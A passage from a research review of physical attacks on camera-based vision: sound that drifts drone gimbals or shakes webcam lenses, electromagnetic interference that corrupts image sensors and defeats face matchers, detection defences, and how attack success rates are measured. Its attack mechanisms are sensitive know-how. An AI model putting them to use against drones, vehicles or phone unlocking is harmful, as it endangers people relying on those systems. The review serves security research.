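| MOTR | 13.5 | 18.9 |
| MOTRv2 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| MeMOTR | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Samba | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| CO-MOT | 5.9 | 6.6 |

Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that the simulated attacks are more effective in dense crowds, but three of the five trackers lost fewer points there. The main results compare the attack with clean video and not with random blur of the same strength, so they don't show how much the optimisation adds. Computing the perturbation took about three seconds per frame and required the camera's own pictures, which would be hard to get during a live attack.

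### Turning a drone's camera towards the wrong person

Drones often carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps it steady. A false gyroscope reading makes the gimbal turn the whole camera. Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026), in *Banshee*, used this to make a drone switch from the person or vehicle it was following to another nearby. The tracker may still correctly label the new target as a person, so the error is one of identity, not classification.

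An ordinary vibration would turn the camera back and forth and leave it where it started. To produce a steady drift, the attacker monitors the gimbal and inverts the sound wave whenever the movement reverses. In simplified form, the angular velocity is then

$$\omega(t) = s\,\omega_{\max}\,\big|\sin(2\pi f_d t + \phi)\big|$$

where $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for the chosen direction, $\omega_{\max}$ is the peak velocity, $f_d$ is the frequency after aliasing and $\phi$ is the starting phase. The average velocity is $2\omega_{\max}/\pi$. A peak of 0.5 rad/s, for example, would turn the camera by about 18 degrees in a second.

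Trackers generally rely on an object moving only a little between frames. Some predict its next position from its past movement, and others search near its last position for something that looks similar. When the camera swings, another person may appear where the target should be. The attacker plans this swing by running a substitute tracker. The attacker also needs an identical gimbal for preparation and live measurements of the scene and the gimbal's direction.

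Li and colleagues simulated two gimbals and five trackers. The trackers switched targets in 75.0% of trials and lost the target in another 18.6%. A tracker designed to ignore similar objects switched most often, in 92.6% of trials on one gimbal and 97.2% on the other. Once the camera had moved, that tracker's ability to recognise objects helped it keep following the wrong one.

The paper describes switching as negligible when there is no attack, but one tracker, SORT, switched in 11.1% of undisturbed trials. It lost its target in 75% of trials in gusty wind. A high rate of lost targets is therefore weak evidence that sound caused SORT to fail.

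The physical experiments included ten trials in each of 11 conditions, and the overall switching rate was 79.1%. Ten of the conditions used a drone on a bench, with the sound source either attached to the gimbal or about 10 centimetres below it. In the only flight condition, the drone hovered at about 5 metres with the sound source attached to its gimbal. Its built-in tracker switched targets in six of ten trials and lost the target in two more. Six switches in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of about 26 to 88%.

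Li and colleagues conclude that the attack does not require physical access to the drone. Their bench tests support this only for a speaker a few centimetres away, and they did not test a remote source in flight. The conference reviewers questioned whether other gimbals would have an axis as easy to disturb as the one in these tests.

### A camera with no stabiliser

Sound can also shake the camera's parts directly. In *Giving AI a Headache* (2026), Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested a webcam with no image stabiliser. They think low, audible tones moved its lightweight autofocus lens. The webcam filmed 100 photographs on a monitor, and the object detector YOLO11 processed the recordings. At the most harmful frequencies, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and average confidence by over 7%.

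The detection rate in this study is the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5. An object that vanishes from the output does not lower the rate, and a confident false detection raises it, so the rate is not comparable with the success rates of the hiding attacks above.

Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues argue that low tones could work from farther away than ultrasound because air absorbs them less and they bend around obstacles more easily. But they did not vary the distance, and they fixed the webcam rigidly to the speaker, so vibration could have reached it through the mount. They tested only one camera, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Unlike ultrasound, the tones could also be heard by people nearby.

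### Isolation, filters and cross-checks

Neither Ji and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report testing the main defences they discuss, so the argument for each defence is based mostly on how it works.

Acoustic isolation surrounds the motion sensor with foam, metal-fibre fabric or a sound-blocking structure. This weakens the vibration before it reaches the sensor's moving mass, but adds weight and cost, and a louder source may overcome it. Isolation may also do little against a device attached to the housing, because vibration can then travel through solid parts.

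A low-pass filter, which removes fast signals and keeps slow ones, reduces the aliasing. It has to act before the sensor samples the signal, because afterwards the false movement is as slow as real movement and the filter would keep it. A simple filter reduces a vibration at 100 times the filter's cut-off frequency to about 1% of its original amplitude. However, an amplifier ahead of the filter can overload and turn the vibration into a constant offset, which the filter doesn't remove, so the amplifier needs enough range to handle the vibration.

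Changing when the sensor takes its readings is another option. Random timing prevents the vibration from settling into a steady false value. Alternatively, the sensor can average two readings taken half a vibration apart, since

$$\sin(2\pi f t) + \sin\!\Big(2\pi f\big(t + \tfrac{1}{2f}\big)\Big) = 0$$

Real camera movement hardly changes in so short a time, so the average preserves it. Both methods require changes to the sensor's electronics, so they are more practical for new products than for cameras already in use. Neither method, nor a filter, would stop sound from shaking a loose lens, as happened in the Los Alamos experiment.

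A microphone could help the system detect an attack without any change to the motion sensor. The microphone would have to pick up ultrasound, and the system would have to distinguish an attack from harmless sources, such as other cars' parking sensors. The microphone might miss a device that sends vibration mainly through the housing. Detecting an attack doesn't restore the picture, so the system would still need a safe response, such as relying on other sensors.

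Software can compare the gyroscope's readings with movement estimated from the pictures, without extra hardware. It must first account for the stabiliser's own correction, which also moves the picture. If the gyroscope then registers a turn that does not appear in the pictures, one of the two measurements is wrong. This check seems well suited to detecting a gimbal that drifts over many frames. It is less suited to detecting blur within a single exposure, because the image may return to its starting position before the next frame, and heavy blur makes visual movement harder to estimate. Li and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker might also manipulate the visual estimate.

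Li and colleagues found that the attack succeeded less often when they limited the gimbal's turning speed, and that running the camera at 60 frames a second instead of 30 also reduced target switching. However, a speed limit would make it harder for the drone to follow a target that really is moving quickly.

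## Electromagnetic interference with the image sensor

Electromagnetic interference acts on a camera's wiring. It can pass through a plastic case and, unlike light, does not need a clear path to the lens. Researchers have used it at close range to make object detectors miss cars and face-recognition software reject the right person. On CMOS sensors, the type in phones and most other cameras, attackers have mostly been able to damage the picture but not to choose which wrong label the classifier gives it.

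### How wiring picks up a signal

A signal wire and its return path form a loop. An alternating magnetic field of peak strength $B$ and frequency $f$ that passes straight through a loop of area $A$ induces a voltage with a peak of

$$V = 2\pi f B A$$

A camera's circuits respond much more strongly at some frequencies than at others, so an attacker normally experiments on a camera of the same model first to find those frequencies. The range is short because the magnetic field from a small transmitting coil falls with the cube of the distance beyond a few coil widths, so doubling the distance takes about 64 times the power.

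The effect of the interference depends on whether the voltage enters before or after the image is digitised. Before digitisation, a pixel's brightness is an electrical charge or voltage, so even a small added voltage can change the recorded value. Once the image has been converted to bits, interference changes it only if it is strong enough to flip a bit.

Many camera cables also send each signal as two opposite voltages, $D_+$ and $D_-$, and the receiver subtracts one from the other. If interference adds $n_1$ to the first wire and $n_2$ to the second, the receiver gets

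$$(D_+ + n_1) - (D_- + n_2) = (D_+ - D_-) + (n_1 - n_2)$$

Equal interference on both wires cancels out, but any difference between them remains.

### From single pixels to lost rows

An early attack targeted CCD (charge-coupled device) sensors, which are now found mainly in scientific and industrial cameras. A CCD sends the charge from all its pixels through one shared amplifier and converter, one pixel after another. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, added a voltage before digitisation, so that the recorded brightness became

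$$Y = \alpha\,(C_l + C_m), \qquad C_m \geq 0$$

where $C_l$ is the charge from light, $C_m$ is the injected charge and $\alpha$ is the amplification. Since $C_m$ cannot be negative, the attack can only brighten pixels.

Köhler and colleagues inserted a text banner into a dark picture from 3 centimetres away by varying the electromagnetic signal as fast as the sensor read its pixels. Google's image-recognition service read the text. They could not choose the banner's position or control its colours, because the attacker in their scenario has no access to the camera's output. Random noise was enough to disrupt barcode reading, and at the most vulnerable setting, software read the codes in only 1% of frames. Two CMOS cameras resisted the attack, and the researchers concluded that the weakness came from the CCD design.

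In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) exploited a different weakness in CMOS cameras by corrupting the data on its way from the sensor to the image processor. The cable carries one row of pixels at a time. The receiver they examined discards any row with errors it cannot correct, and the next row takes its place.

A lost row can change the colours below it in the image. On the sensor, rows of green and blue filters alternate with rows of red and green ones. After a lost row, the processor treats green values as red or blue, and red and blue values as green. A leaf with RGB values of (60, 160, 60) becomes roughly (160, 60, 160), which is purple, while a grey wall at (120, 120, 120) does not change. A second lost row restores the correct order, so the wrong colours form a horizontal band between the two lost rows.

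Losing many rows also mixes frames. The processor's memory still holds the previous frame, and if the new one is too short to overwrite all of it, the bottom of the image comes from the previous frame. If the end-of-frame signal is also lost, rows from the next frame can appear there instead.

Jiang and colleagues produced these effects from up to 30 centimetres away on eight cameras, including five consumer products in their original cases. They timed the interference by picking up the faint field that leaks from the camera's data lines, and this timing let them control the position, width and number of the bands.

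The object-detection tests used 100 driving pictures, displayed on a monitor and filmed with three of the cameras. One band caused at least one error in 82.7% of attempts on YOLO v3 and 98.5% on Faster R-CNN. On average across the detectors, hiding objects succeeded in 77.2% of attempts, creating them in 60.0% and altering them in 27.8%. An attempt counted as a success if it affected any object, so a crowded street gave the attacker many chances to succeed. The main experiments were untargeted, though the paper also includes preliminary targeted trials.

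### Rainbow bands without lost rows

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, produced translucent red, green and blue bands in images from a CMOS camera. They think the interference changed the pixel values before digitisation, which they infer from the images because no rows were lost. They placed the antenna about 5 centimetres from the cable, but how the signal got from there to the sensor's analogue circuits remains unknown.

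The colour filters may explain why the bands have several colours. If the injected voltage peaks mostly on red-filtered pixels in one part of the picture and on green-filtered pixels in another, the processor will reconstruct bands of different colours. Köhler and colleagues had seen the colour of injected noise change between frames for a similar reason.

The camera was a five-megapixel module attached to a hobbyist computer, and the paper does not mention any shielding. The researchers displayed 93 street scenes on a monitor and hand-labelled the people, vehicles and traffic lights in the recordings. The table shows each detector's recall, the share of labelled objects it found, and its mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 for how completely and accurately it found them.

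| Object detector | Recall, no attack | Recall, attack | mAP, no attack | mAP, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 71.9% | 51.3% | 0.775 | 0.632 |
| YOLOv8 | 75.0% | 55.5% | 0.797 | 0.684 |
| YOLOv10 | 77.4% | 60.7% | 0.820 | 0.672 |
| YOLO11 | 70.9% | 55.0% | 0.774 | 0.647 |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.2% | 73.5% | 0.832 | 0.793 |
| DETR | 74.5% | 70.2% | 0.724 | 0.657 |

Under attack, the four YOLO detectors each missed 16 to 21 more objects in every hundred than they did without it, while Faster R-CNN missed less than one more. All four YOLO detectors were "nano" versions, the smallest of their families, so the difference may be due to their size as well as their design. Without the attack, the detectors already missed 23 to 29% of the objects.

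Zhang and colleagues could make the bands denser or sparser by changing how quickly the signal's strength varied. They did not try to place a band over a particular object or obtain a chosen label, and they report the drop in accuracy rather than an attack success rate.

### Interference with face recognition

In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) tested an ordinary Samsung phone without opening or modifying it. They held a wire loop around the front camera, at most 3 centimetres from the phone, and coloured vertical lines scrolled across the picture. The phone's own case was the only barrier and did not prevent the attack. They attribute the lines to disturbed timing in the sensor's readout, but they did not measure the signals inside the phone.

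A face matcher compares two pictures and accepts them as the same person if they are similar enough. The researchers displayed the faces of 50 people on a laptop screen and filmed each for eight seconds with the interference off and on. The table shows how often each matcher rejected two frames of the same person, at a setting that would accept 0.1% of pairs of different people. The last column shows what the paper calls attack success, the share of people whose rejection rate increased at all.

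| Face matcher | Rejected, no attack | Rejected, attack | People with any increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% | 56% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% | 56% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% | 58% |
| buffalo_l | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| antelopev2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VeriLook | 0% | 22.0% | 22% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100% | 96% |

The 100% rejection rate highlighted in the paper's introduction comes from DINOv3, a general vision model not trained specifically on faces. At a setting that accepts 5% of pairs showing different people, the rate was 73.2%. The 96% in the last column also doesn't fit the other two figures for DINOv3, because if it rejected every attacked pair but only 0.7% of clean ones, the rate should have increased for everyone.

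The attack may have had little effect on the first three matchers. Random variation alone would raise the rejection rate for about half the people, and the measured shares are only slightly higher. At a more lenient setting, GhostFaceNet's average rejection rate fell from 7.6% to 7.1% under attack, yet the paper counts the attack as successful for 54% of people. VGG-Face's rejection rate without the attack rose from 5.2% to 7.2% when the researchers made the setting more lenient, which should only lower it. This unexplained rise is almost as large as the attack's apparent effect on VGG-Face.

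The clearest result for a product in use comes from VeriLook, a commercial matcher. It made no errors on clean recordings, but with the interference on, it failed in every frame for 11 of the 50 people. With so few people, the true rate of such failures could be anywhere from about 12% to 36%.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka compared frames from the same clip, so both pictures in an attacked pair contained the interference. To unlock, a phone would compare the disturbed picture with a clean one stored earlier, so the failure rate could be different.

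The paper also reports how often a matcher accepted an attacked face as a different person. For VGG-Face, this reached 96% at the setting that wrongly accepts 5% of comparisons between different people. But at that setting, a face compared with 49 strangers should match two or three of them on average even without an attack. The paper gives no rate for clean recordings, so it is unclear how much of the 96% the interference caused. The attacker also could not choose which person the face would match.

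The researchers recommend matchers trained with ArcFace, a method that pushes different people's faces further apart in the model's internal representation. The two unaffected matchers were trained with it, but so was GhostFaceNet, which was affected. The researchers suggest that model size may explain the difference, since the unaffected models were much larger.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that MagShadow, a 2025 study of targeted and untargeted attacks on image classifiers and object detectors, achieved success rates of up to 99% on CCD cameras. They do not give a separate rate for targeted attacks. They also describe the rainbow experiment as covering CCD sensors, but it used a CMOS camera, so their summary may be unreliable on other details too.

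### Simulating the attack

Collecting attacked pictures takes radio equipment and about a minute and a half per picture. *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that imitates the row loss from *GlitchHiker* in about half a second per picture. The program deletes chosen rows from the raw picture, moves the rows below them up, fills the gap at the bottom and reconstructs the colours as usual. If it deletes rows 100 and 150, for example, the 49 rows between them move up by one and form a coloured band. Deleting $m$ separate rows produces $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ bands, and if $m$ is odd, the last band extends to the bottom of the picture.

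To test the simulation, the researchers filmed 100 photographs displayed on a monitor with four types of CMOS sensor, with and without interference. They worked out which rows each real attack had removed, deleted the same rows from the clean picture, and measured how similar the result was to the attacked picture, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Comparison | Raw pictures | After colour reconstruction |
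|---|---|---|
| Two clean pictures | about 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Real attack and simulation with the same rows | about 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Real attack and simulation with random rows | about 0.5 | 0.67 |

The raw simulated pictures matched the real ones about as well as two clean pictures matched each other. However, the program was given the rows to delete and does not predict which rows a given signal will remove, so it models the damage to the picture but not the signal's path from the transmitter to the camera.

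Object detectors also lost similar amounts of accuracy on real and simulated pictures. The paper calls the two sets "statistically indistinguishable" because none of its tests found a significant difference. With only about a dozen models in each comparison, the tests could have missed a real difference. The smallest p-value was 0.094, not far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

In the simulation, 1 to 20 coloured bands at random heights also reduced the accuracy of image classifiers, from 71 to 49% for ResNet50, from 70 to 55% for a vision transformer, and from 68 to 57% for Inception v3. Object detectors often lost more. Mask R-CNN's mAP, for example, fell from 0.69 to 0.34. A face matcher trained with ArcFace fell from 84 to 77%, so this training does not fully protect against the bands. All these attacks were untargeted.

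Zhang and colleagues then used simulated images for adversarial training. They took 1,000 photographs, fine-tuned three object detectors on 700 of them and tested them on the other 300. The table gives a stricter version of mAP, averaged over several thresholds for how closely a box must fit its object.

| Object detector | Clean pictures, original model | Attacked, original model | Attacked, after training on clean pictures | Attacked, after training on attacked pictures |
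|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| YOLOX | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Training on attacked pictures recovered about a third of the lost accuracy for DETR and YOLOX, and less than a quarter for Faster R-CNN. The fair comparison is between the third and fourth columns, because both sets of models had the same amount of extra training. By that comparison, the attacked pictures themselves improved Faster R-CNN's score by only 0.02. Every attacked picture in the test was simulated, so it is unclear whether the gain carries over to real interference. The paper also doesn't report whether the training reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

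### Watching pixels that should stay black

Shielding can weaken interference, but some can still enter through the openings a camera needs for its lens and cables. *Anti-ESIA* (2024) describes a software defense that discards part of the image to limit the damage. Zhang and colleagues report that this preserves at least about 80% of a model's original performance.

*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer, simple test that detects the attack using optically black pixels, without analyzing the scene. Many sensors have these pixels, which are covered so that no light reaches them. The camera uses them to measure its electronic noise and correct the rest of the picture. Their values should stay nearly constant whatever the camera is pointed at, so unusual variation suggests that a signal has entered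 the electronics.

For the $M$ black pixels in a frame, with values $K_j$ and average $\bar K$, the program calculates the standard deviation

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(K_j-\bar K)^2}$$

and raises an alarm if $s$ exceeds a threshold set for that type of sensor. Across the experiments on one sensor, $s$ averaged 1.5 without interference and 40.4 with it. The calculation took 0.135 milliseconds per frame on a small hobbyist computer. A neural network detected the attacks almost perfectly but needed 100 to 200 milliseconds on much more powerful hardware.

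The table gives the area under the ROC curve and the equal error rate, at which missed attacks and false alarms are equally common.

| Sensor | Columns of black pixels | Area under the ROC curve | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 | 0.996 | 2.7% |
| IMX219 | 16 | 0.980 | 4.2% |
| IMX708 | 4 | 0.992 | 0.9% |
| IMX378 | 4 | 0.991 | 1.2% |

These rates may be somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose each threshold on the same data they used to report the errors. The best threshold for one sensor was almost twice that for another, so each sensor type needs its own calibration. A false-alarm rate of about 1% per frame causes many false alarms an hour in continuous video, unless the system waits for several suspicious frames before raising an alarm.

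Manufacturers rarely give users access to a sensor's built-in black pixels, so the researchers also imitated these by covering part of the normal sensor with opaque material. They argue that the two kinds of pixel differ only in the cover, and they report that a major sensor manufacturer confirmed the method is feasible, but they give no results from built-in black pixels.

### The security guarantee and its assumptions

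The paper's mathematical guarantee applies to a simpler test, which raises an alarm if any black pixel exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Let $N(x)$ be the probability that normal noise stays at or below $x$. If the designer accepts a small false-alarm probability $\varepsilon$, the threshold should satisfy

$$N(\theta) = 1 - \varepsilon$$

The paper prints $\varepsilon$ on the right-hand side, but that would raise an alarm on almost every clean pixel. If an attack raises the black pixels by $\delta$ in each of $r$ rows, and the noise in each row is independent, the probability that it goes undetected is

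$$P_{\text{miss}} = N(\theta-\delta)^r$$

If the attack has a 90% chance of escaping detection in each row, and the rows are independent, it has only about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection over 50 rows. If the rows are perfectly correlated, the chance remains 90%.

The same multiplication makes false alarms more likely. With 1,944 rows and a false-alarm probability of 0.1% per row, about 86% of clean frames would trigger an alarm. Keeping this to 1% of frames would require a probability of roughly 0.0005% per row. The guarantee also doesn't apply directly to the standard-deviation test in the table, which combines all the rows before producing a result.

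Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to video. They calculate that, at an error rate of 2.7% per frame, an attack has a chance of about $10^{-47}$ of going undetected for 30 frames in a row. This assumes that the frames are independent, but an attacker who finds a signal that the detector misses can keep sending it, so one missed frame makes the next miss more likely.

An adaptive attacker would have to change the visible pixels while leaving the black pixels almost undisturbed. The attacker could try weakening the signal, but in the experiments the black pixels still showed interference when its coloured bands were barely noticeable. At 20 centimetres, the black pixels' values looked normal, but the bands had also disappeared.

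An attacker could also switch the signal off whenever the sensor reads its black pixels, but this would take very precise timing in every row. Zhang and colleagues argue that the signal would still reach the black pixels of the next row, because the exposures of neighbouring rows overlap. That argument applies better to interference with the pixels themselves than to interference with the cable, which carries the values one after another.

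Short pulses may be a more practical problem for the detector. The shortest pulse in its tests lasted about a fifth of a frame, while those in *GlitchHiker* were more than 60 times shorter and affected only a few rows. The guarantee is weakest when $r$ is small, and averaging over the whole frame can hide a brief disturbance. If the receiver discards the corrupted rows, their black pixels never reach the detector. The researchers did not test such short pulses or any adaptive attacker. Counting the rows could help detect these pulses, because Jiang and colleagues found that raw video files recorded under attack were shorter than normal.

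## How attack success and robustness are measured

Researchers who tested electromagnetic interference measured success in three ways. Jiang and colleagues counted the attempts that affected at least one object in the picture. The team behind the rainbow bands reported how many fewer objects each detector found, and Fitzsimmons and Czajka counted the people whose faces a matcher rejected more often than before. Nobody can convert one of these figures into another without the raw results, so comparing the attacks requires first checking how each study defined success.

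### What counts as a success

Suppose an image classifier $f$ receives $n$ attacked pictures. Let $x'_i$ be one of them, $y_i$ its true label and $t_i$ the label the attacker wants. The untargeted and targeted success rates are

$$S_{\text{untargeted}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[f(x'_i) \neq y_i\big], \qquad S_{\text{targeted}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[f(x'_i) = t_i\big]$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, decline to sort attacks by this distinction because a small change to the objective function turns one kind into the other. That is true of the computation, but the results can be far apart, as they were for the 3D-printed baseball.

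Measuring attacks on an object detector also requires matching boxes to objects. Köhler and colleagues matched boxes by overlap alone when they counted hidden objects, so a car relabelled as a boat would not count as hidden. They counted an object as "appeared" if its box in the striped frame matched no box in the clean frame. If the stripes made the detector detect a real bicycle that it had missed in the clean frame, the bicycle would count as a false object.

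Labelling the objects by hand avoids this problem. In the study of optically black pixels, Zhang and colleagues annotated 90 attacked street scenes and counted a creating attack only where a detection matched no labelled object. They also confirmed that every picture had caused an error in at least one of three detectors. Such a collection is useful for testing an alarm, but it can't be used to measure a success rate because it contains only successful attacks.

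Creating attacks have no real object to count, so researchers usually divide the number of successes by the number of frames or attempts. The rate depends on how much the attacker specifies in advance. In simulated attacks by Ji and colleagues, blur created an object of any class far more often than an object of a class chosen in advance.

A detector outputs a box only if the box's confidence score reaches a threshold $\tau$. If an attack lowers the score of a stop sign from 0.9 to 0.5, the detector misses the sign at $\tau = 0.6$ but still finds it at $\tau = 0.4$. A higher threshold therefore makes attacks that hide objects look stronger and attacks that create false ones look weaker. It also makes the detector miss more objects even without an attack. In the experiments with patterns projected onto a stop sign, the threshold was 0.6 for Mask-RCNN and 0.4 for Yolov3. These values gave each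 detector its best accuracy on a standard benchmark, which is a fair way to choose them because it does not depend on the attack. The threshold for Google Vision was only 0.01, so a strict threshold cannot explain why that service missed the sign so often.

### Errors that would have happened anyway

Wei and colleagues define the success rate over the $N$ objects that a model recognises correctly when there is no attack:

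$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i$$

Here $F_i$ is 1 if the model still recognises object $i$ under attack and 0 if it does not. This removes the baseline errors, but it requires the same picture with and without the attack. That is easy to get when a program adds stripes to a recorded video but impossible on the road, because no two drives produce the same frames.

If only the overall error rates are known, with $e_a$ under attack and $e_b$ without it, a simple correction is

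$$c = \frac{e_a - e_b}{1 - e_b}$$

Entomologists use the same formula to allow for insects that would have died without the insecticide. The correction assumes that the two sets of frames are equally difficult and that the attack never repairs an error. Then the attacked error rate is the baseline error rate plus a share $c$ of the frames that the model would have classified correctly without the attack, which gives $e_a = e_b + (1-e_b)c$. If the attack repairs a share $r$ of the baseline errors, the formula underestimates $c$ by $r\,e_b/(1-e_b)$. With a baseline error rate of 30% and a fifth of those errors repaired, the underestimate is 8.6 percentage points.

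The table applies the correction to results from earlier sections.

| Test | Error under attack | Baseline error | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, fast-method prints | 63.6% | 20.2% | 54.4% |
| Inception v3, least-likely-class prints | 40.0% | 28.9% | 15.6% |
| YOLOv5, rainbow bands | 48.7% | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, rainbow bands | 26.5% | 25.8% | 0.9% |
| VGG-Face, interference | 7.6% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

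The classifier misclassified 40% of the least-likely-class prints, but it would probably have misclassified most of those without the attack. For a targeted attack, $e_b$ should be the rate at which the model gives the attacker's chosen label with no attack. The unoptimised ghost images at five metres had a 10% success rate, against 12.5% expected by chance. The corrected rate is therefore slightly below zero, so there is no sign that the attack had an effect at that distance.

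### Why a thousand frames may be only a few trials

In the road test with a projected pattern, the two object detectors missed the stop sign in over 77% of frames. Suppose that a detector misses each frame with probability 0.77 and that the camera records 30 frames of the sign. If the frames are independent, the probability that the sign goes unseen in all of them is

$$0.77^{30} \approx 0.0004$$

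If an attack hides a sign in 77% of frames on average, and the frames all succeed or fail together, the probability that it hides the sign for a whole second is 0.77. If the frames are independent, it hardly ever does so. Real video lies somewhere between, because neighbouring frames show almost the same sign from almost the same place. The per-frame average doesn't distinguish these cases, so a study could instead report the longest run of misses in each drive, or the share of drives in which the detector never detected the sign.

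Correlation also makes results look more certain than they are. If each video has $m$ frames and two frames from the same video have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ frames contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ji and colleagues recorded 1,800 frames in 12 videos. With a correlation of 0.5, these are worth about 24 independent frames.

A better method is to calculate one success rate for each video or drive, then estimate the uncertainty from the differences between them. Ji and colleagues' four creating attacks succeeded in 17.1, 75.7, 43.9 and 37.9% of frames. Treating their 600 frames as independent gives an average of 43.7% with a 95% interval of about 40 to 48%. Treating each video as one observation widens the interval to roughly 5 to 82%. The wider interval is still approximate, because it rests on four values and the attacker's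 goal differed between scenes, but it reflects much more accurately what four recordings can establish. With more videos, a researcher can also repeatedly resample whole videos with replacement, recalculate the average each time and report how much it varies.

Köhler and colleagues used only every tenth frame, and their error bars show the standard deviation of the results per video. Their seven million altered frames came from only 75 videos, and the number of videos, not the number of frames, limits how well the result applies to new scenes.

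### Designing a robustness test

Wei and colleagues rated ten ways of physically applying an adversarial perturbation, including stickers and eyeglasses. They rated light and attacks that exploit the camera as the least robust. This rating is a judgement based on only seven studies, but it is consistent with the sharp effects of ambient light and exposure time described in earlier sections.

A report of a robustness test should state whether the attacker can prepare a new attack for each condition. The researchers who projected patterns onto a stop sign computed new ones for each light level indoors. Their results therefore show what a prepared attacker can achieve at each level, but don't measure how well a single pattern works when the light changes. They came closer to testing this when they reused the indoor patterns on the road.

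A thorough test would vary distance, angle, ambient light, speed, camera and model. Varying distance and model adds no drives, because each approach covers a range of distances and researchers can run any number of models on the same recordings. Three angles, four light levels, three speeds and two cameras still make 72 combinations. Testing each combination five times with the attack, five times without it and five times with a control takes 1,080 drives. At about three minutes each, that is over 50 hours, so in practice researchers would have to choose a smaller set of combinations. They should choose it before seeing any results, or they may end up testing mainly the conditions in which the attack works.

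Fixing the timing of an attack in advance prevents anyone from picking the most successful seconds afterwards. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a projector casts false lane lines onto the track for eight seconds, starting at the fifth second of each run, while the platform records its steering.

An evaluation that covers a wide range of some conditions can still be limited by others. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* reports testing its infrared display on 12 models, at distances up to 20 metres and in varying light, but with only two traffic signs. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of stickers along the edges of signs, varied distance and angle and first confirmed that all four models classified the clean signs correctly in the same positions. However, the signs were A4 prints. A print 21 centimetres wide looks as large at half a metre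 as a 60-centimetre sign does at 1.4 metres, so the size of the sign in pixels would be more informative than the distance.

*Ghost Attack* takes the phantom experiments as evidence that higher-resolution sensors are easier to deceive. But the products compared in those experiments also differed in software, so supporting the claim would require a test that changes only the resolution.

A report should include the conditions under which the attack failed. The "up to 84%" in the summary by Sayles and colleagues is the attack's success rate for one mug, one chosen label and the shorter of two exposure times, so readers need the other results to know how typical it is.

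The control should be an unoptimised disturbance of equal strength, such as a random pattern from the same projector or the same amount of blur in a random direction. Without it, a high success rate may only mean that the model performs poorly under bright light or blur. The control should also physically resemble the attack. Bouzidi and colleagues point out that a vibrating lens spends most of the exposure near the two ends of its swing, which doubles the edges of an object, while Gaussian blur softens them evenly. A vibration of the same size with randomly chosen settings would therefore be a fairer control than Gaussian blur.

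Simulations also need a physical limit, because a program can apply more blur than a stabiliser can cause. Bouzidi and colleagues based their limits on the calibration data from *Poltergeist* and state that stabilisers typically reach the end of their travel at 1 to 3% of the picture's width, or 19 to 58 pixels in a picture 1,920 pixels wide.

### The seven attacks compared

The table takes one main experiment for each attack. The last column lists whatever came closest to an unoptimised control.

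| Attack and target | Type of test | Result | Conditions varied | Baseline error | Nearest thing to a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern projected onto a stop sign; detectors and classifiers | Physical | Sign missed in 0.4 to 100% of frames | Distance, angle, light, model | Given for one light level | Patterns made for other models |
| Ghost image in the lens; sign classifier | Physical | Chosen label in 0% of attempts at noon, 51% at dusk | Distance, light, camera | Given for test images only | Shrunken picture of a sign |
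| Phantom sign or pedestrian; commercial systems | Physical, whole product | Car slowed or stopped; no success rate | Size, duration, time of day | No rate given | Signs with altered outlines |
| Laser stripes; object detectors | Filmed stripes added to videos | Up to 90% of objects hidden | Exposure, stripes, model | Removed by the definition | Stripes not optimised for any model |
| Infrared pattern on a sign; classifier | Physical | Chosen label in 84.5 to 99.4% of frames | Distance, angle, speed, camera | No errors under the plain lamp | The lamp without a pattern |
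| Sound against the stabiliser; object detector | Physical | Object hidden in 98.3% of frames | Road scene | Not given for the same drives | Other sounds, for the motion sensor only |
| Interference with the sensor; object detectors | Physical, scenes on a monitor | 0.7 to 20.6 points fewer objects found | Model, density of bands | Given | Bands not optimised for any model |

The success rates can't be used to rank the attacks by strength because they were measured under different conditions. The 98.3% rate for the sound attack comes from four short videos with a speaker 10 centimetres from the camera, while the 51% rate for ghost images is a targeted success rate measured outdoors from four metres away. The infrared experiment has the clearest control, which used the same lamp without the film. The projection experiment also has a useful control. At 120 lux, patterns made for the object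 detectors never fooled one of the sign classifiers, so bright light on the sign was not enough to fool that classifier.

### From a model to a whole car

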